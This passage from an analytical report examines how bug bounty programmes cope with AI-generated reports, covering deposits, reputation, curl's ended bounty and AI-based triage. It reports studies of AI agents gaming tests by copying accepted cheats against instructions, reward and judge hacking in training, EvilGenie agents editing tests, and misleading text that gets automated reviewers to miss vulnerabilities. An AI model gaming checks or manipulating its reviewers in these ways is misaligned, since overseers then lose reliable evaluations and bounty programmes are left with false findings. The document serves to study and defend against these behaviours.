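Some cryptocurrency programmes charge reporters a deposit. Code4rena takes 25 USDC (about $25) for each bounty submission. According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, it refunds the deposit if the report is valid or describes something the programme decides not to fix, and keeps it if the report is invalid or spam. Cantina lets each programme set the amount, and gives $100 as an example. An ordinary rejection costs nothing under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, but the platform can keep the deposit for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, and deliberately inflated severity.

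The Ethereum Foundation requires reporters to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before submitting its bounty form, and it gives no refunds, even for valid reports. In the economic model, this raises c, the cost of sending a report, while Code4rena's deposit raises k, the cost of a rejection. Both give reporters more reason to check a finding before submitting it, but someone who has confirmed a real flaw still loses the fee, whereas they get the deposit back.

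Code4rena's $25 deposit is about right for small bounties. For the $500 bounty in the earlier example, if reviewers pay for 1% of false reports, the deposit is enough to make an agent's operator check reports, but it falls just short if they pay for 5%. Larger bounties need larger deposits. Even at a 1% error rate, $25 is too little for bounties above roughly $2,460, and a $50,000 bounty would need a deposit of about $505. Code4rena accepts only high and critical flaws, which tend to earn large bounties, so it depends heavily on the runnable proof of concept it also requires.

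Cantina's deposit addresses inflated severity, which an accuracy score misses because the underlying bug is real, but a $100 deposit is probably too small. In the earlier example, claiming that a $500 flaw was worth $5,000 added $450 to the expected payment, while losing the deposit nine times out of ten would cost only $90 on average. The deposit would have to exceed $500 to make the exaggeration unprofitable. Cantina also has to decide whether the reporter exaggerated on purpose, which is hard to tell from a report.

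Stenberg's views on fees have changed. In May 2025 Willison (2025) quoted him as wanting to charge people for wasting curl's time, if he could. Two months later Stenberg called a fee "rather hostile" for an open-source project and said that neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. When he announced the end of the bounty in January 2026, he added that international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work. He also said a fee would put off some people with real findings, but he didn't rule out charging later.

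Cryptocurrency platforms avoid most of the practical problems because their reporters already have digital wallets. Deposits could still deter people with real findings, and this may matter more now that people compete with agents. A $25 deposit is a minor expense for a company running an agent, but it could put off a student, especially one who doesn't trust the programme to judge fairly. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, favours deposits but recognises that sham programmes could open just to collect them. Destroying the money, as Ethereum does, removes that temptation because the programme doesn't keep the deposit when it rejects a report.

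### One account, many copies, and a model in training

A reputation score works on someone who will keep the same identity and wants to keep submitting. Both are likely true of an operator such as XBOW, because its ranking helps sell its product.

An operator can also run copies of its agent under many accounts. In March 2026 Bugcrowd linked a number of accounts to security companies that seemed to be training AI systems on its reviewers' decisions. The companies submitted reports with little substance from several accounts and used the decisions as rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Bugcrowd did not name the companies, but it announced permanent bans for this practice and 30-day suspensions for accounts that submitted ten or more invalid reports in a row because of unchecked automation.

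Bans don't work if a banned operator can open another account. For this reason, Bugcrowd began requiring proof of identity in May before anyone could submit to a managed bounty programme, and HackerOne introduced a similar rule between July and September. An operator with 50 accounts would now need 50 people willing to let it use their identities. HackerOne reports that its ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but doesn't give a figure. The number of reports was still 22% higher in the third quarter than in the second. HackerOne made several changes around the same time, so the effect of identity checks alone is unclear.

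Identity checks can't help when the accounts belong to different people who use the same model. Suppose the model tends to report one kind of false flaw, and 1,000 newcomers each use it honestly. If each is allowed three trial reports, they could submit 3,000 copies of the same mistake before their scores stopped them, because each person's score reflects only their own reports.

A model in training has no account, but a penalty for false findings can serve the same purpose as reputation. It may work better than reputation does on people, because every deduction affects training, while a person can ignore a bad score. In *Countdown-Code*, larger deductions for detected cheating led to less of it. However, the developer has to apply the deduction and correct it when a verdict changes. HackerOne gives a reporter seven points as soon as a programme marks a report triaged and, under its *Reputation*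 rules, takes them back if the report doesn't end as resolved. A developer who rewards a model at the first verdict may have finished training it before the verdict changes.

| Measure | Operator with one verified account | Same model under many accounts | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | Works well if the operator wants to keep submitting | Each account gets free attempts before the score limits it | Works only if the developer deducts points for rejected findings |
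| Cap on open reports | Encourages the operator to choose its best findings | Total grows with the number of accounts | Slows the supply of verdicts |
| Deposit or fee | Works if reviewers seldom pay for false reports | Costs the same per report however many accounts there are | No direct effect on the model |
| Ending payment | Removes the cash but leaves other benefits | Same | No effect if the verdict is the reward |

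### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Rejections might also deter others, because people who see a programme reject a fake report may conclude that faking isn't worth it. Deterrence is presumably one purpose of curl's promise to publicly ridicule people who send AI slop. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something close to this on AI agents.

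The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code that targeted the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. They could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the file contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat.

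In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat alongside the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, the share of agents who copied a teammate's accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when they were also told that an audit had reversed the decision and the teammate had been penalized.

Rejection had some effect, since the 34% rate is far below the rate for accepted cheats, but that is still about eight times the rate among agents who saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejecting it removes the permission, but agents can still see code that works on a problem where honest code always fails. A rejected bug report could similarly show an agent which kinds of evidence look convincing.

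Warnings worked better. With one cheater in view and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two such messages, 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents ignored the warning. An honest agent's note in the shared file, explaining why it had stopped, made almost no difference. An operator whose agents share a memory of past submissions should therefore probably put warnings in the agents' instructions or messages rather than rely on a list of rejections. Removing rejected cheats from the memory might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

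The experiments are limited evidence about bounties. They used programming problems instead of security flaws, and most used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents also risked nothing. The results give reason to doubt that agents learn honesty from seeing others fail, but they don't show that a penalty on the agent's own score or its operator's money would be ineffective.

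### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl's bounty began in April 2019. By the time it ended on 31 January 2026, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 for each flaw. For most of that time, roughly one report in seven was real. In the two years to March 2022, curl confirmed 17 of 129 reports (13%), and Stenberg puts the usual rate in later years somewhat above 15%. In 2025 it fell below 5%.

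Most of the fall in the confirmation rate came from the growing number of reports. Stenberg's comparisons suggest that reports to curl roughly doubled, from about 75–90 in 2024 to 180 in 2025. With 15% confirmed in 2024 and 5% in 2025, the number of real vulnerabilities probably fell only slightly, from about a dozen to nine.

| Period | Paid? | Where people reported | Volume | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
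|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About one report every two days | Below 5% |
| 1 to 21 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | 20 reports in 21 days | None |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower, but no figure published | No figure published |
| May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | 12 awaiting the next release |

January figures from AMR (2026), a hacker who writes for Bugcrowd's blog, show that curl was receiving almost as many reports just before it stopped paying as it was in May. Ending payment seems to have reduced the number of reports for about a month, after which the volume came back and the reports were much better. Curl had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities with half the release cycle still to go, and it was about to pass 30 published vulnerabilities for the year before the end of June.

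The quiet February is the best evidence that ending payment had an effect. HackerOne dates the industry-wide surge in AI-driven reports from that month, so curl's reports dried up just as other programmes' reports were increasing. Fear of ridicule probably doesn't explain the drop, because curl had no way to publish invalid reports through GitHub's system.

But curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day it stopped paying bounties. Stenberg wondered whether the people he calls "sloptimists" hadn't found the new address yet. The team disliked GitHub's system for other reasons and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, and the flood of high-quality reports began sometime that month. The return could have made curl easier to find again for both careful and careless reporters. Because the payment and the address changed together, we can't tell from February's reports which mattered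 more.

Better models are a more convincing explanation for the return than anything curl did. Good AI-assisted reports had started arriving while curl was still paying bounties. In September 2025, according to AMR, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems that he had found with AI tools and checked himself. About 50 of them were real bugs. By the spring, many more people could do something similar.

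AMR feared that without payment, hackers would stop looking at curl and its bugs would pile up for attackers to find. In the first few months, the opposite happened. Some skilled people may still have left, and a project can't count the reports they would have sent. If they did leave, others more than replaced them.

### Projects that kept paying

Payment alone can't explain why curl suffered so much in 2025, though Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. According to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed roughly flat or fell slightly over the four quarters before curl ended its bounty. curl may have been an obvious target for people asking a chatbot to find a flaw because it is unusually well known and is written in C, a language in which memory errors are common and easy to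 imagine.

The comparison also ended just as conditions were changing. Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, almost exactly curl's rate for January. Its team kept paying and raised its Signal requirement instead. Node.js therefore no longer shows what happens when a project changes nothing, and its team hasn't published enough about later reports to show which project made the better choice.

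In May the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run through HackerOne that had paid for curl's rewards, cut its payments sharply. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the reward for a medium-severity flaw fell from $1,843 to $297, and the reward for a low-severity one fell to $68. All of curl's recent vulnerabilities have been low or medium severity, so a bounty from the fund would by then have been worth very little, which narrowed the difference between paying and not paying.

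Other programmes that still paid for reports struggled in the spring, just as curl's unpaid reports were improving. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty in April because of what it called a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing. It hopes to resume once it has better filters. Zcash Community Grants, which funds work on the Zcash cryptocurrency, cited curl's experience in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*.

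In the most recent case, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026. The programme covers software such as the Go programming language and Angular. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid. Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. Unlike curl, which stopped paying for reports but kept reading them, Google closed this route entirely, so even people who don't want payment have fewer ways to report a problem. Google's cloud programme may still accept reports of some of the same flaws.

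The contrast between curl and Google in October looks like good evidence that money attracts bad reports, but some of it may arise because the two programmes label reports differently. curl's reporters often find ordinary bugs that its maintainers gladly fix, as they did after Anthropic's November scan. A programme that pays only for security flaws could call the same findings invalid. People have also sent slop to projects that never paid anyone. Together, the cases suggest that payment increases the share of bad reports, but it is unclear by how much.

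Google still pays for improvements to its open-source projects through a separate programme, and asks researchers to use it. Improvements may be better to buy from agents than vulnerability reports. Stenberg has had little trouble with AI-written code changes, because about 200 automatic checks test each one before anyone at curl spends time on it. No equivalent checks exist for a claim that existing code is dangerous. A change can still pass every check without improving security, so somebody has to decide whether it was worth paying for.

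### Agents that don't work for cash

Ending payment removes b, the bounty, from the economic model. A reporter may still want public credit for a confirmed flaw, which works like a smaller bounty because it comes only with acceptance. Suppose the credit is worth $50 to the reporter and reviewers make no mistakes. If there is also a $500 bounty, a person whose time to write a report is worth $40 gains on average by sending any report with more than about a 7% chance of being real. Without the bounty, that threshold rises to 80%. For an agent that writes the report for 50 cents, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to only 1%.

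Ending payment could therefore discourage people who write reports by hand far more than it discourages agents. That fits what happened at curl, where by October every recent report involved AI to some extent, although better tools could have produced that result without any change in payment. A project that stops paying can't count on receiving few reports. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, the platform's identity checks don't cover unpaid programmes, so the project may lose those checks as well as the bounty hunters.

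An operator that trains a model on a bounty programme's verdicts gets training data from every report, including the rejected ones. Expert validation would cost it $50 to $500 a report under Pesoli and colleagues' assumptions, but the programme provides it free. If a verdict is worth $50, 20% of candidates are real and there is no bounty, the deposit would have to exceed about $62 to make sending unchecked reports unprofitable. That is more than twice what Code4rena charges.

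A programme can make its verdicts less useful for training models by giving fewer details. Ethereum discards reports that are out of scope or have no proof of concept without replying, though an operator can eventually work out what silence means. Honest newcomers also lose explanations that would help them improve. curl, by contrast, publishes its valid and invalid reports, so anyone can train a model on its decisions without submitting anything.

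When a developer trains an agent against its own verifier or a benchmark, no outside programme pays for the findings, so the developer has to change what earns points. Ending a bounty may still be worthwhile for a small project, because it saves money and gives people with nothing to report one less reason to submit. It doesn't necessarily save time, because a real vulnerability still needs a fix, an advisory and a discussion with the finder. In May, with no bounty to offer, Stenberg was working longer hours on curl than ever before.

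## Automated triage: when an AI decides which reports are real

Scores, caps and fees can change how many reports arrive, but somebody still has to decide which ones are real. Bounty platforms increasingly give that work to AI agents. This could make the number of reports manageable, but anyone who found a weakness in a platform's AI reviewer could use it to get false reports past every programme that relies on that reviewer.

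### Why platforms are automating triage

HackerOne's third quarter of 2026 was its busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. In a November update, the company says AI agents now process close to half of all reports. The agents close what HackerOne considers clear-cut spam, duplicates, and informative or not-applicable reports. HackerOne says they match or beat its analysts on these simpler verdicts, but it gives no error rates. In October, reports moved through triage at about 2.4 times the rate of a year earlier.

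HackerOne claims on its marketing page for *Hai Triage* that 60–80% of submissions are invalid. HackenProof, another bounty platform, says that most raw submissions are duplicates, out of scope or false, and lets programmes choose how much of their triage to automate. Automated triage can also be cheaper. Elastic pays roughly $2 for its system to analyse a typical report, while an engineer who spent 30 to 60 minutes on it would cost $50 to $250 at the hourly rates that Pesoli and colleagues assume.

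Anthropic's scans of open-source software show that AI can produce findings faster than people can check them. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked fixed.

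Anthropic itself counts 629 of the 5,087 reported findings as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. Even on that count, only 12% of the reported findings have a fix. Fixes take time, so the other 88% aren't necessarily worthless, but maintainers still have to read them.

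Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, or 17%. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. This avoids the bottleneck by leaving the triage to the maintainers.

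### Inside an automated pipeline

An automated pipeline usually starts by checking that a report is complete. At YesWeHack, a model fills in fields from the description and the proof of concept, so analysts receive every report in the same format. False reports pass this step easily because a language model can write something plausible for every field. A real report may do badly here if its evidence isn't text. Zheng and colleagues found that models often misjudged reports that relied on screenshots or videos.

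The pipeline then checks for duplicates. An invented flaw usually passes because nobody has reported it before, while a real flaw may resemble an earlier one so closely that the system closes the report by mistake.

Matching is hard even among a company's own findings. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as findings that match another of Anthropic's own, and says the company had already reported many of them. VulnCheck instead took the rise as a sign that other people had found the flaws first.

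Elastic's system rejects roughly 70% of reports before trying to reproduce them. Claude first reads each report to identify the realistic attacker and check whether that person already has equivalent access and whether the attack needs an unusual setting. It also applies rules about Elastic's products. For example, some of them make web requests by design, which a general-purpose model could mistake for a flaw. Because the system runs nothing at this stage, it could reject a real flaw that is poorly explained, even if the proof of concept works.

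If the analysis recommends a test, Elastic runs the reporter's steps on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. About half of the tested findings work. Others fail because the researcher used an old version or because the product was behaving as intended. A real flaw could fail if it needs more time than the test allows or a sequence of browser actions that Elastic hasn't automated yet. A false report can pass if its proof produces the expected effect without a vulnerability, as in the RECEIPT experiment. Still, tests like this one and AnyPoC's checker give the reviewer evidence that the reporter didn't write. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt credits his agent's success to fixed tests instead of a language model's verdict.

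When the system estimates severity, an inflated claim succeeds if the model accepts the reporter's account of the harm. Early versions of Elastic's system repeated a report's language without checking it in over 30% of analyses. Elastic added a second AI review, which scores the flaw before seeing the first score. In validation tests, this review caught inflated scores, misapplied rules and similar errors in about 15% of cases. A system designed to catch exaggeration may also lower an honest reporter's fair rating. Feng and colleagues point out that random errors do limited harm to a queue, while consistent inflation changes which flaws people fix first.

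Finally, the system hands the report to a person or closes it. At Elastic, an engineer makes the final decision on every report, and the pipeline stops if the two AI reviews fundamentally disagree. But the engineer starts from a finished analysis and might not question it. At HackerOne, agents can close a report themselves, and a person reviews the closure if the reporter comments. This review helps a confident researcher more than a beginner who assumes the verdict must be right. An operator can also have its agent comment on every closure, which would send all of its closed reports to human reviewers.

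### Writing for the reviewer

Reporters have long tried to influence reviewers. The invented curl reports were long and alarming, other reporters argued at length for trivial findings, and the HackerOne insider used intimidating language. Threats should have less effect on an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired or worry about a public dispute. But a reviewer that only reads reports has little else to judge by, so it could be as easily swayed by tone and framing as a human.

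This suggests a fifth prediction, that reports optimised against an AI reviewer will drift towards whatever the reviewer rewards. The reviewer would accept a growing share of them, but the share describing real flaws would not rise as much. The prediction fails if both shares rise together.

There is good evidence that the text accompanying code affects how AI reviewers judge it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gave eight models the same code with different text around it. The text changed how readily the models called code vulnerable, but not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code, so when they caught more real flaws, they also raised more false alarms.

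*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, researchers refined misleading descriptions of code changes until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities, though cruder attempts sometimes backfired by making the reviewers suspicious. In another, misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples. A third found that separating code from unverifiable comments protected a reviewer better than telling it to distrust the comments. These experiments tried to hide real flaws, whereas a dishonest bounty hunter wants a reviewer to see flaws that don't exist. Even so, a reviewer of bounty reports should probably examine the code and the proof before it reads the reporter's story.

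Training experiments test the drift more directly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou, who trained models on school maths problems with a language model judging the answers. As predicted, the judge passed more and more answers while their accuracy stayed flat. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions learned to fill its explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary.

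But a blind spot doesn't always lead to exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes training models against a maths judge with a deliberate flaw. One model began exploiting the flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 answers that triggered it. The model never learned to exploit the flaw in a run where it produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts. Bounty hunters may find blind spots faster because they can share tips and guess what a reviewer likes.

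Reports could also drift toward what an AI reviewer accepts, even if no one is dishonest. In August 2026 YesWeHack released a plugin for Claude Code that helps hunters structure findings and spot missing evidence before they submit. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with the YesWeHack Claude Kit plugin*, pwnii (2026) warns that an unsupervised assistant can inflate the impact, invent details and add padding. The plugin is meant to prevent this, and asking for missing evidence should produce better reports. But if reporters and reviewers use similar models, a report can satisfy the reviewer partly because both models favor the same kind of report.

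The prediction has good support from maths problems, but no published experiment seems to have tested it by training an agent to write bounty reports against an AI reviewer.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify 1,989 public HackerOne reports as valid or invalid. It was right about 82% of the time, but accepting every report would have been right about 86% of the time. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports and 72% of the invalid ones, while DeepSeek accepted 56% of the invalid ones. The models had only the text of the reports, not each programme's rules. Giving them a list of common reasons for rejection helped.

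Elastic's system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. On a sample of 300, five rounds of adjustment raised precision from 52% to 68%, so people had still rejected about a third of the reports the system accepted. Elastic found that rules tuned on this sample worked less well on its full set of more than 3,300 reports. For example, the system was too strict on cross-site scripting. Elastic has not yet published the system's accuracy on new reports, which would be a better test.

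Language models do much better on some related tasks. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested them on alerts from code-scanning tools at a company. Methods that combined a language model with conventional code analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. However, nobody had written those alerts to persuade a reviewer.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides the best evidence that a language model can recognise cheating. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, a test script and most of the test cases. The agents could edit any of these files, so they could cheat by copying the expected answers into the solution or by changing the tests.

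The researchers compared three ways of catching cheating. They ran each solution on test cases the agent had never seen, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked a language model to judge the problem and final solution. People then reviewed the suspicious cases. On problems with clear and correct tests, GPT-5 as the judge wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known cheating.

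Held-out tests added little. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were cheats, three relied on shortcuts that only worked for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed every hidden test.

The judge's good result rests on very few cases. The comparison of judges included 12 confirmed cheats, and the published rates imply that only about four were on the clear problems. On the nine or so problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 made two false accusations and missed two cheats. People also reviewed only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

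Programming contests are also unusually easy to judge. The judge sees the full problem and a short solution, and copied answers are visible in the code. By contrast, whether a bug is a vulnerability often depends on a threat model that may not be in the code, and the reporter has a reason to make the bug sound serious. The agents in EvilGenie were also not trained against the judge. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large codebases, and cite work in which judges did substantially worse there.

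### When most reports are false

Even an accurate reviewer can accept more false reports than real ones if real ones are rare. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% are real (roughly curl's rate in 2025), and its AI reviewer accepts 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. It would accept 45 of the 50 real reports and about 48 of the 950 false ones, so just under half of the accepted reports would be real. The reviewer would judge 94.8% of the reports correctly, slightly less than the 95% it would get by rejecting everything.

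| Situation, per 1,000 reports | Real reports accepted | False reports accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% real; reviewer accepts 5% of false reports | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 20% real; same reviewer | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% real; reporters have learned to get 20% of false reports accepted | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 5% real; GPT-5's error rates in Zheng and colleagues' test | 46 | 689 | 6% |

The first reviewer would still be very useful for sorting, because people would read 93 reports instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 real flaws. It would be a poor way to pay bounties automatically, and a worse way to train an agent, since more than half of the rewards would go to false findings.

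Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate needs to be read with the same care. Its true positives include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the rate doesn't measure how many reports are worth acting on.

### Random audits and separate reviewers

People could also check a random sample of the AI's decisions. In the example above, the reviewer rejects about 907 reports, five of which are real. Auditing a tenth of them means reading 91 reports, almost as many as the reviewer accepted, and about 59% of such audits would miss all five real ones. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find individual reports that were wrongly rejected, but over many months they can show whether the reviewer rejects too many real reports. HackerOne measures its agents against human analysts, but doesn't say whether people check a random sample of closed reports.

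Auditing accepted reports gives quicker warning of drift, even if nobody knows which trick reporters are using. If people check 20 accepted reports, they should find about ten real flaws at first. If reporters learn to get four times as many false reports accepted, a sample of 20 should contain only about four real flaws.

Audits can also deter false reports if failing one costs enough. Suppose the platform audits a share a of accepted reports before paying a bounty b, and a reporter loses an amount K when an audit exposes a false one. If auditors make no mistakes, and ignoring the small cost of writing a report, sending a false report stops being profitable when K reaches

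b × (1 − a) / a

For a $500 bounty, the penalty needed to cancel the expected profit from a false report is $500 if half of the accepted reports are audited, and $4,500 if a tenth are. The AI reviewer's error rate doesn't affect these figures, because a false report earns money or risks the penalty only after the reviewer accepts it. No ordinary platform could collect $4,500 from an anonymous student, but a developer training an agent can easily deduct nine times the reward. Rare audits should therefore work much better in training than in a bounty programme.

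The developer also needs a reviewer that plays no part in the training reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every trained model eventually got almost the highest possible score from the judge used to train it. When that judge didn't reason before answering, a separate judge's scores revealed severe reward gaming that the training scores had hidden. When the training judge did reason, the separate judge's scores rose too. But the separate judge was also a language model, so the models may have learned to give better answers or just to get high scores from both judges.

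A different model is only partly independent of the training judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, some exploits learned against one model family partly fooled a judge from another. A replayed proof or a person who examines the evidence is less likely to share the training judge's blind spots.

Operators can train agents on a bounty platform's verdicts, as Bugcrowd suspected some security companies of doing, so platforms can't keep their reviewers entirely separate from training. Automatic closure makes such training easier by returning verdicts quickly. A platform can at least keep its audit results private and publish only totals.

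Elastic's system does not currently learn from past reports, so no one can gradually shift its standards by submitting a series of crafted ones. Elastic plans to start feeding its engineers' decisions back into the system. If the engineers merely approved the AI's analysis, the system would learn to repeat its own mistakes, so Elastic would need some decisions from people who examined the evidence before seeing that analysis.
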